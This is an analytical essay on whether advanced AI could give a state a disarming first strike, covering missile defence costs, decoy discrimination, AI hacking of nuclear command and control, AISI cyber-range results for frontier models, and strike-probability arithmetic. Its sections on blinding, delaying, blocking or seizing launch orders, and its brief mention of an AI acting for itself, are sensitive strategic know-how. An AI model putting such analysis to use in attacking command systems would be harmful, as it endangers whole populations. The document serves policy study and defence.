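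A laser would avoid the interceptor's flight time. The 2003 study estimated that a 3-megawatt laser held on a solid-fuel missile for 5 to 20 seconds could disable it from up to 300 kilometres away. The laser on some American destroyers has a power of 60 kilowatts, a fiftieth as much. The newer study reports wide agreement that lasers able to destroy intercontinental missiles will not be feasible within 15 years. That forecast assumes ordinary progress, and no law of physics prevents anyone from building a more powerful laser. But at a range of 300 kilometres, it would take about 1,800 evenly spread laser satellites to keep an average of one within reach of a launch site, although each could attack several missiles in turn.

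A machine-learning system would need data from the other side to learn to tell decoys from warheads. Winter-Levy points out that rivals have every reason to hide data about their decoys. They could also add misleading features to missile tests that they expect others to watch, so that an AI learned the wrong clues. A country may not need a flight test to check that a balloon hides a warhead properly, because it can do much of the work indoors.

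A superintelligence might do better by collecting new data. During the 1980s, American researchers considered pushing on the objects with beams of particles or light, since a balloon would move much more than a warhead. Mass is harder to fake than temperature or shape, because a missile can carry only a few heavy decoys. The defence would still need a powerful beam within range of every object, and would have to test them all in less than half an hour.

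### Offence against defence

Laura Grego co-chaired the American Physical Society study and directs global security research at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. She considers a reliable shield against intercontinental missiles a fantasy, according to the Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space's *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*.

The study she co-chaired explains why the offence tends to keep its advantage. A major defence system takes a decade or more to build, so its designers have to guess what it will face. Rivals can watch them build it and choose the cheapest response, which might be more missiles, better decoys or an attack on a few large radars. The system gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals begin arming against it long before then.

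The study estimates that a system of 5,500 orbiting interceptors, meant to stop ten Hwasong-15s, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to set up. That is $10 billion to $18 billion per missile, while each additional missile would cost the attacker about $20 million. The defender would therefore spend 500 to 900 times as much as the attacker, which the study rounds to 1,000. The study accepts that cheap commercial rockets and satellites could cut the system's cost tenfold or more, but after a tenfold cut the defender would still spend at least 50 times as much.

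Much of Grego's case depends on rivals having time to respond. If AI allowed one country to build a shield in two years instead of ten, its rival might not be able to add enough missiles in time, though adding decoys would be quicker.

### How cheap would an interceptor have to be?

In Pimpale's illustration of the cost-exchange ratio, the defence spends $10 million on an interceptor to stop a $1 million missile. He expects AI to cut hardware costs tenfold, which would only make the two sides' costs equal. His example of a reversed ratio, a $100,000 interceptor, would require a hundredfold cut.

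The example also assumes one interceptor per missile. If each missile releases n objects that might be warheads, and the defence fires s interceptors at each, the ratio is

cost-exchange ratio = n × s × (price of interceptor)/(price of missile)

The American ground-based system would need four or five shots per object, and the table uses four. It leaves out the small cost of the decoys.

| Price of an interceptor | One shot, no decoys | Four shots, no decoys | Four shots, nine decoys |
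|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| $1 million | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

With nine decoys and four shots, the defence breaks even only when an interceptor costs $25,000, 1/400 of the starting price. A missile with several real warheads would make the ratio worse. But an AI that could reliably recognise decoys would help the defence as much as a tenfold cut in price, moving it from the last column to the one before it.

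Interceptors in orbit would hit the missile before it released its decoys, but most would be too far away to reach it in time. Pimpale proposes tens of thousands of them. If stopping one more Hwasong-18 in a salvo took 1,600 extra interceptors, they would cost $160 million even at $100,000 each, which is 160 times his figure of $1 million for a missile.

A rich country might accept a terrible ratio if it could afford the total. At $1 million each, 36,000 interceptors would cost $36 billion, not counting the satellites that carry them, and the United States could pay that. The ratio matters most when the other side has time to build more missiles, and much less if the war has already started and the other side has only a handful left.

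### Weapons that go around the shield

Even a perfect shield against ballistic missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. President Vladimir Putin has announced several designed to get past American defences. One is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of kilometres under water, where space-based interceptors could not reach it. If it travelled at 100 kilometres an hour, it would take 50 hours to cover 5,000 kilometres, which would give defenders time to look for it. But even a slow weapon could deter an attack if the attacker believed it would arrive.

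Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Cruise missiles fly low through the atmosphere, out of reach of interceptors in space but exposed to fighter aircraft. The roughly 30 cruise missiles in Iran's attack on Israel all failed or were shot down, though the defenders knew the attack was coming. Gliding warheads that can manoeuvre, and short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast, would be harder to stop.

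Winter-Levy mentions the cruder option of smuggling small nuclear devices into the enemy's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia to attack its bombers. The government would have to trust a few people abroad with a nuclear weapon, perhaps for years, and discovery of the weapon could start the war it was meant to prevent. A state that feared losing every other means of retaliation might still take the risk.

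## Could it block or take over the launch order by hacking?

Even if a state's weapons survive an attack, a few leaders must still get a launch order to crews in silos, submarines and trucks, some of them thousands of kilometres away. An attacker that could block that order would not need to find the weapons or shoot down the missiles. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking is the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and also the hardest to assess.

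Hacking suits AI better than the other methods do. Malware needs no factory, costs almost nothing to copy, and faces no physical barrier as hard to overcome as seawater. An AI can practise on computers and quickly find out whether an attack has worked. An attacker could also prepare in secret, whereas rivals would notice thousands of new interceptors going into orbit.

### How an order reaches a missile

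In peacetime, a state uses NC3 to track its own weapons, update its war plans and gather information about enemy forces. During an attack, NC3 has to show leaders what is happening, let them confer, and carry their decision to the forces. The American systems include satellites, radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, and fixed and mobile command centres. Submarines are hard to reach because most radio waves don't penetrate seawater. The US Navy uses very low frequencies, which penetrate a short distance, and keeps aircraft that can transmit them if an attack destroys the stations on land.

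Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI might help an attacker track command vehicles and aircraft, but a deep bunker doesn't depend on staying hidden. A hacker could target the messages passing in and out without destroying the bunker.

### Four aims, from blinding to control

A hacker could have four different aims. Against a well-designed system, each is probably harder than the one before.

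| Aim | What the attacker must do | How long it must last | What the victim could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind early warning | Hide an attack from satellites and radars | Minutes, until the warheads land | Retaliate with whatever survives |
| Delay the order | Slow down every fast route to the forces | Minutes or hours | Retaliate late |
| Block the order | Close every route | Until the weapons are gone | Fall back on arrangements made in advance |
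| Take control of the weapons | Send false orders that machines and crews accept | Until the attacker has used or locked them | Disconnect the weapons by hand |

Blinding early-warning systems could prevent launch on warning. The Russian and American rule that two kinds of sensor must both detect an attack may help an attacker hide a real strike, because suppressing warnings from one kind might be enough to leave leaders in doubt. But nobody can hide the explosions, so the victim would soon know it had been attacked.

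The value of a delay depends on what else the attacker is doing. If leaders need at least 15 of a land-based missile's 30 minutes of flight to respond, as Pimpale estimates, they have at most 15 to spare. A hack that used up those minutes could keep silo missiles in the ground until the warheads landed. Without incoming warheads, the same hack would achieve almost nothing, because the victim would repair its communication links and still have all its missiles. Winter-Levy similarly argues that a delay might give the attacker time to track mobile launchers and submarines. A delay of a few hours wouldn't help against a submarine the attacker couldn't find. The most useful order to delay might be the one that sends mobile launchers out of their garrisons, because until it arrives they stay at locations the attacker knows.

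To block an order, the attacker must close every route and keep them all closed. If there are n independent routes and the attacker has a chance q of closing each one, its chance of closing them all is qⁿ.

| Chance of closing each route | 3 routes | 5 routes | 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |

The bottom row shows that a very good hacker could still do well by this arithmetic, though it may not know how many routes there are. But routes that share software may not be independent, so one flaw could close several of them. States reduce this risk by building networks that use different software and radio frequencies, including some that may not be digital. In October 2010 a hardware fault cut the link between 50 American silo missiles and their underground control centres for about 45 minutes, but the Air Force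 said it could still have launched them from an aircraft.

Taking control of the weapons is harder still, because both people and machines must accept the false order. Many American weapons need a code to arm, and no single officer can launch a missile. A hacker who stole the codes would still need crews to act on them, or some way around the crews. British submarines reportedly have no such coded lock, so an attacker could not disable their missiles by withholding a code. This ranking of difficulty is only a rule of thumb, since a careless design could leave a weapon's controls easier to reach than the early-warning network.

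### How good is AI at hacking?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI on simulated networks called "cyber ranges". The table shows how often each model completed the whole attack. Anthropic makes Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Results published | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
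| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a company network with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model had completed it before April. The April version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version that AISI tested in May succeeded in six of ten. Some of that increase could be luck, because ten attempts are a small sample. The newer version could also complete Cooling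 Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, while the April version could not.

Luck can't explain the December results, because Zero Energy has much stronger security and its designers planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) attributes the successes to unintended attack paths. AISI had spent five months preparing the test, and a model solved it on the test's first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts and adds that a fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

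AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded the February trend and completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the set.

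These tests were easier than an attack on a well-guarded military network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of Zero Energy. The models ran without their normal safeguards, and a set-up error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. One important Windows protection was off. Automatic software guarded the machines, but no human or AI team was watching for intruders. With such a team watching, the models would have had to stay hidden for most of a day. The earlier ranges did not penalise models for setting off alarms, whereas a single alarm could be disastrous for someone attacking NC3.

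The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, therefore warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying the tests provide no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". But Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks by themselves. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

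Attackers already use AI against governments. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These organisations run large office networks, which have many more users and outside connections than a launch system.

### What Mythos did to classified systems

A remark about American classified networks seems much more relevant to NC3 than the earlier evidence. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had taken only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service.

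An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, reported in NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together on highly sensitive government systems, and the model had found some vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

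The remark spread online as a claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted it in *The Economist*, then said it would be a mistake to read it literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

Even the official's version is worrying, because these networks have expert defenders and no ordinary internet connection. But the testers had the owner's permission, so they didn't have to get in from outside or hide from guards. No public account identifies the systems or indicates that any carried nuclear orders.

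### Attacking a network that the attacker has never seen

An "air-gapped" network has no connection to outside ones. IAPS lists air-gapping among the reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, because nuclear command systems might be isolated so thoroughly that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable them. An air gap is a serious obstacle, but attackers have crossed one before. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. NC3 also can't be completely sealed, because it has to take in data from sensors and send out orders.

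Stuxnet shows how much preparation such an attack can need. Its makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type. It did its damage gradually over months, and Iran replaced the broken machines. An attack on NC3 would have to work at a chosen minute, against equipment that outsiders may never have seen. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker could not test its malware on the real network, because a trial might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to build a model of the target, and the model could be only as accurate as the attacker's information. A superintelligence could probably infer a lot from stolen designs and suppliers' records, but it could not deduce a recent repair that a technician never recorded.

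Old equipment makes this harder. Until 2019, an American system for sending messages to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. But old programs may contain flaws that nobody has looked for in decades. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office reported that military testers had also routinely found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. In one case, two testers took full control of a system within a day.

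In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford University, argues that modernisation involves a trade-off, because every useful new function makes the software more complex and gives an intruder more to exploit. He also worries about systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, because more people and machines connect to them and an enemy has reasons to attack them even in a conventional war. His argument suggests that governments can make hacking harder by limiting what their systems do, though commanders may not want to give up the extra functions.

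### AI on the defender's side

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before an attacker does. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that, by Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities between April and late May 2026. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Defenders of NC3 would have some advantages over an attacker with equally good AI, because they have the source code and the real equipment and can test them as often as they like.

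Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them, and the fixes can go wrong. In November 2026 the NSA's classified communications network went down. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the outage to efforts to patch PHP, a common program for running websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). A government would be much more cautious about changing software that carries launch orders, so a known flaw might stay unpatched while engineers tested the fix.

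A defender with weaker AI might miss flaws that a superintelligence could see. The NCSC says that AI models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best ones, and expects some to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If that gap lasts, a nuclear power could soon search its own systems for flaws with AI nearly as good as its rival's. But if AI started improving much faster, being a few months behind could mean having far less capable AI. The weaker side could still disconnect equipment, add another radio link or go back to paper codes, none of which requires superior AI.

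### When no order comes

Some states have planned for the loss of contact with their leaders. The letter of last resort aboard a British submarine may tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or join an ally's forces. An attacker cannot change the letter by hacking, because it is on paper in a safe. Cutting communications may make the commander more likely to open it, since prolonged silence from Britain is part of the evidence that the country has been destroyed. A cleverer attacker would fake signs of normal life, such as broadcasts and routine naval messages, but it would have to keep this up for weeks and pass the navy's own checks. If the deception failed, the submarine would still have its missiles.

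Russia's Perimeter system poses a similar problem. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would broadcast the order to fire as they flew over the missile fields. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still worked. If an attacker cut Moscow's links during a nuclear strike without also disabling Perimeter, it would create the conditions in which those officers are supposed to act. Outsiders don't know how much of the process is automatic or what condition the system is in.

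Other arsenals may be more exposed to hacking. Pakistan stores its warheads and missiles separately, so its forces would need orders to join them before anyone could fire, which gives a hacker more messages to block. But people have to handle the weapons, and they can send orders by courier if the network fails.

### How a hack could provoke a launch

An intruder would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time to be ready at the right moment, and the victim might find it there. Lin explains that the victim would struggle to tell what the intruder wanted, because software that only copies secrets can enter in the same way as software that will later disable the network. So a spy checking whether a rival was about to attack could look like someone preparing a first strike.

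A government that made this discovery at a calm time could disconnect the affected machines and protest. In a crisis, it might fear that it would soon be unable to order a launch. Leaders who had planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions might then decide to launch on warning, or even before any warning came. Some states have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to such interference. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 listed attacks on command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could bring a nuclear response, and Russia's published nuclear policy of 2020 contains a similar condition. A North Korean law of 2022 requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. These statements may be partly bluff, but an attacker would have to take them into account before hacking the network.

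A hack could also weaken the checks that stop false alarms. In June 1980 a faulty chip made American warning displays show thousands of incoming Soviet missiles. Officers dismissed the alarm after they found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. If they had known that a hacker was inside the network, they would have had less reason to trust those readings.

Ordinary faults would also be harder to interpret. When the NSA's network failed in November 2026, there were no immediate signs of a cyberattack, and early suspicion fell on software upgrades, according to *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Officials had several days to work out the cause, but leaders would have less than half an hour if a warning network failed while missiles might be on their way.

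## How certain would an attacker have to be, and would leaders act?

A disarming strike has to work against submarines, launchers, silos and command systems at about the same time. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no weapon survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. On average, three weapons survive.

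An attacker that destroys each of n targets with probability p has a chance pⁿ of destroying them all. The last column of the table gives the reliability the attacker would need against each target to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all.

| Separate targets | Chance that none survives at 99% each | At 99.9% each | Needed against each for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86% | 99% | 99.66% |
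| 60 | 55% | 94% | 99.91% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99.995% |

Missiles on the same submarine count as one target. If all 300 missiles were on 15 submarines at sea, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each submarine would have an 86 per cent chance of destroying them all, but missing one would leave 20 missiles. Missile defence would also improve the attacker's odds. If the 300 missiles were separate targets and defences had an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one that survived the strike, the chance that none got through would rise from 5 per cent to 74 per cent.

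This arithmetic shows that a system can be superb by any ordinary military standard and still fail at this task. It does not rule out a disarming strike, because an attacker with a 99.999 per cent chance of destroying each target would almost certainly destroy all 300.

### Shared errors and the missing rehearsal

Real failures are seldom independent. Suppose the attacker relies on one AI to identify every target, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI has learned the wrong clue and misses them all, but otherwise the strike destroys every weapon. The attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any given weapon, and three weapons still survive on average. But the chance of destroying them all is now 99 per cent instead of 5, and in the other 1 per cent of cases the victim keeps its whole arsenal.

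Simply multiplying the probabilities can therefore make a disarming strike look harder than it is. But shared errors also limit the attacker's chances. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has misunderstood how the enemy hides its launchers, better missiles cannot raise the chance of success above 90 per cent. The attacker may also not know what the limit is.

Testing could only partly establish whether the weapons were reliable enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon met the 99.98 per cent standard, the attacker would need about 17,500 successful tests in a row. Even those might not reveal a fault that appeared only when hundreds of weapons, sensors and radio links operated together while the enemy reacted. Running more simulations would not reveal it either if they all contained the same wrong assumption.

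An attacker can safely rehearse some parts of the strike. An AI could predict where each launcher would be tomorrow, then check whether it was right. American submarines similarly followed Soviet ones for years without firing. A long record of correct predictions would be good evidence that the tracking worked, but only for the weapons the attacker knew about, because a launcher it had never noticed could not produce a failed prediction.

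### How large a gain would justify the risk?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for the point at which a first strike becomes worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the strike succeeds, V the gain from success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of striking. The expected result is qV − (1 − q)D − I. If waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero, the attacker breaks even when

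V = (I + (1 − q)D)/q

The table sets D at 100 and I at 1.

| Chance of success (q) | Gain needed (V) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2 |
| 95% | about 6 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 5% | 1,920 |

If a strike has an even chance of success, the prize has to be worth slightly more than the damage from a failed strike to justify attacking, but at a 95 per cent chance it has to be worth only about 6 per cent of that damage. A leader who applied the formula literally might accept a one in 20 chance of national ruin in return for lasting supremacy.

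The formula assumes that leaders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. Most would probably demand better odds. The formula also requires them to know q, which they could not measure. A leader who believed q was 95 per cent when it was really 50 would accept a gamble that needed a prize 16 times as large to be worthwhile.

The value of waiting matters just as much. If leaders expected to lose 50 by waiting, perhaps because a rival was about to gain the same capability, the gain needed to justify a strike at even odds would fall from 102 to 2. A frightened government might therefore accept a much lower chance of success than a confident one would.

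Tan's main subject is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thinks works differently from a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country can avoid retaliation by not attacking, so greater potential damage makes an attack less attractive. But if a badly designed AGI caused a global disaster, it would harm the country that had waited as well as the one that built it. The damage therefore cancels out when a country compares racing with waiting, and in his model even an enormous risk does not slow the race. If Tan is right, fear of catastrophe could deter a disarming strike without slowing the race to build the AI that might make one possible.

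### Would a few surviving weapons be enough to deter?

The formula uses the same value of D whether one weapon survives or 300. Strategists disagree about whether that is reasonable. If three surviving weapons did a tenth as much damage as a full retaliation, the gain needed at a 5 per cent chance of complete success would fall from 1,920 to 210.

According to 80,000 Hours, most academic specialists think that the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters unless the attacker is very confident of destroying everything. If 10 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons got through, the United States would suffer a catastrophe that no political gain could justify. American governments, however, have long preferred damage limitation, reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

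The Cold War standard for "assured destruction" required far more damage than the loss of a few cities. In the early 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined it as killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. Glaser and Fetter (2016) explain that he chose this level largely because additional warheads would have done little more damage. The level was not an estimate of how much damage Soviet leaders would tolerate. American planners calculated that reaching it would take 200 one-megaton warheads, but they counted mainly blast and ignored fire. According to later estimates that included fire, 70 such warheads could kill a fifth of the Soviet population and 40 could kill a fifth of the American population.

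By McNamara's standard, the United States could still have denied China an assured destruction capability in 2016. China then had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, and Glaser and Fetter thought that American forces could easily destroy half of that force. But they advised against trying to keep this advantage, because the United States and its allies could already deter a large Chinese attack with conventional forces, so damage limitation would add little. It would also worsen relations and give both sides a reason to act quickly in a crisis. They cited a prediction that China would have slightly more than 100 such missiles by 2030. SIPRI now counts 475 Chinese launchers for long-range land-based missiles, so limiting the damage China could do has become harder much sooner than they expected.

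Green, Long and colleagues (2017) made the best case for the other side. Like Winter-Levy, they see a nuclear crisis as a contest of nerves. A state that could limit the damage to itself might still function as a society after an all-out war, though badly harmed, while its opponent would not. It would therefore be more willing to take risks, and the opponent would know this. Damage limitation could have this effect without being certain to work, as long as it had a reasonable chance of working and only one side had it.

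Green and colleagues also accuse Glaser and Fetter of contradicting themselves by arguing that American nuclear threats already deter China from using a few weapons in a losing war, but that fear for its arsenal would push China into using them. One answer is that a government may hold back while it believes its weapons are safe, but fire if it expects to lose them within the hour. Green and colleagues concede that the danger of an arms race is a powerful objection, but they doubt that American restraint would reassure China.

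The two views fit different situations. A country at peace has a strong reason not to attack if even a few enemy weapons would survive, because it can avoid all the damage by waiting. Damage limitation makes more sense once leaders believe that a nuclear war is coming anyway, because every warhead they destroy may save a city, but the danger is that this belief may be wrong.

### Geist's case for the side that hides

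All these calculations require the attacker to correctly identify what it sees. Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* argues that AI may make this harder. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, gives two separate reasons computers cannot be relied on to lift the "fog of war".

First, information may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant lies. An AI therefore needs a theory of which data to discount. It cannot safely derive that theory from the same data, because the evidence for it may also be false. A practical reply is that an attacker can compare independent sources, such as cameras, radar and intercepted messages.

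Geist's second reason is that combining the data may take too much computation. Suppose satellites photograph 20 identical trucks on three separate passes. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the trucks across the three passes. With only two passes, a fast algorithm can find the best match, but with three or more, no known algorithm is fast in every case. More pictures can rule out wrong answers, but they also make the calculation larger.

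Lin replies that theorems about intractable problems concern the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. If the trucks are far apart, for example, most of the possible matches are implausible. Lin adds that a nearly optimal answer can be good enough, as it is when delivery companies plan their routes. Both replies are sound for most military purposes, but they fit a disarming strike unusually badly, because a picture that is correct about 295 of 300 launchers would still leave five missiles. Defenders can also create hard cases on purpose by having trucks meet in tunnels and leave in a different order.

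Geist sometimes conflates these two arguments. In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, published as KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear* (2023), he moved from the difficulty of the computation to the inability of a bigger computer to supply missing knowledge. The second problem is much harder for a superintelligence to overcome, because researchers may find faster algorithms, as they did for the behaviour of electrons, but no algorithm can recover a fact that the data do not contain.

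He also argues that AI makes deception better and more systematic. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, describe a technique in which one neural network produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. A defender could use it to imitate the signals of a real launcher, or to fill the attacker's sensors with scenes that make no sense to people or machines. The defender has an advantage because it can train on as many real launchers as it likes, while the attacker has only glimpses of them, some of which the defender may have altered.

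Some evidence supports this view. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. That has not happened. China's army now trains its troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's AI, according to Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*.

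Deception can also help the attacker. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) cites Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, which achieved surprise by hiding the drones in lorries. A superintelligence might make preparations for a strike look like routine activity. In the NPR interview carried by KBIA, Geist said some nuclear wars are winnable, but only if the opponent allows it. His example is a president who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and fails to retaliate until it is too late. An attacker that could cause this mistake would not have to destroy every weapon.

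Green and colleagues add that seeing through decoys is a routine part of long military competitions. A superintelligence might also be far better at spotting decoys than the defender's AI is at making them. Even perfect decoys would not protect a silo from an attacker that could hit all the decoys too. Geist's argument is therefore strongest for mobile weapons and for defenders whose AI is not too far behind.

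It is less clear whether more deception would make the world safer. An essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, suggests that uncertainty may discourage first strikes because no attacker could trust its picture of the enemy. But the same uncertainty might lead states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

### Would a leader believe the machine?

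Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI knew for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might doubt the claim, and might not attack even if he believed it. He could not check the reasoning of a system far cleverer than his advisers, so he would have to rely on its record. A thousand correct answers about less important matters would be reassuring, but China would have worked harder to hide its missiles than to hide anything in that record.

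President Kennedy faced a similar decision during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. General Maxwell Taylor told him that air strikes could at best destroy 90 per cent of the known Soviet missiles on the island. Officials thought the known missiles might be only 60 per cent of the total, so the strikes might have left almost half of the missiles intact. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. He had other reasons, but the missiles that had not been found made an attack much less attractive.

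Leaders do not always demand such good evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because their intelligence services were wrongly confident that it had chemical and biological weapons. Leaders can also be slow to accept a true report they dislike. According to the Modern War Institute essay, American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but some senior officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. A president who wanted a war might be too quick to trust an AI that predicted an easy victory.

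An AI acting for itself would not have to persuade a president, but it would still face the same odds.

### The American monopoly and the nuclear taboo

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until August 1949. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not exploit it because they did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and because they did not want another war or a reputation as the aggressor.

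The American nuclear monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. It did not keep them assembled, and a team of 39 people needed roughly two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. In 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill millions of people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American restraint in these years is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do with a weapon that could end a war in a day.

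The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a closer precedent. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, and new satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had very few missiles able to reach America. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, studied a surprise attack on this small force. He thought the attack had a fair chance of success but that Soviet retaliation might still kill millions of Americans. Kennedy did not order the attack. This supports the view that a few surviving weapons deter an attacker, although moral objections and the hope of a settlement also mattered.

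No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a "nuclear taboo", a widespread feeling that using such weapons first is unacceptable. Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States lost the Vietnam War without using them against North Vietnam, which had none. However, the North's Soviet and Chinese allies had nuclear weapons or soon would, and American commanders doubted that the weapons would be much use against scattered forces in the jungle.

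Survey evidence suggests that the public taboo against using nuclear weapons may be fragile. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that about 60 per cent of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million civilians in an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers in a ground war. A president might be more cautious, because people answering a survey bear no responsibility for the result. A superintelligence might also make the taboo irrelevant by providing ways to disable an arsenal with drones or malware instead of nuclear weapons. Leaders who would never order a nuclear attack might be more willing to approve sabotage, though a failed attempt would carry the same risk of retaliation.

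### Could the threat be enough?

Supporters of the overwhelming-power view can reply that the leading state might only have to threaten a strike, because a rival that believed it could be disarmed at any moment might give in. Green and colleagues' argument suggests that even a partial ability to limit damage could help the leading state in a crisis.

To make a convincing threat, the leading state would have to reveal some of what it can do. It could send its rival a list of where every submarine had been the day before. That would terrify the rival, but it would also show that its submarines were being followed. The rival could then change their routes, search for trackers or put its missiles on higher alert. A vague threat would protect the secret, but the rival might dismiss it as a bluff.

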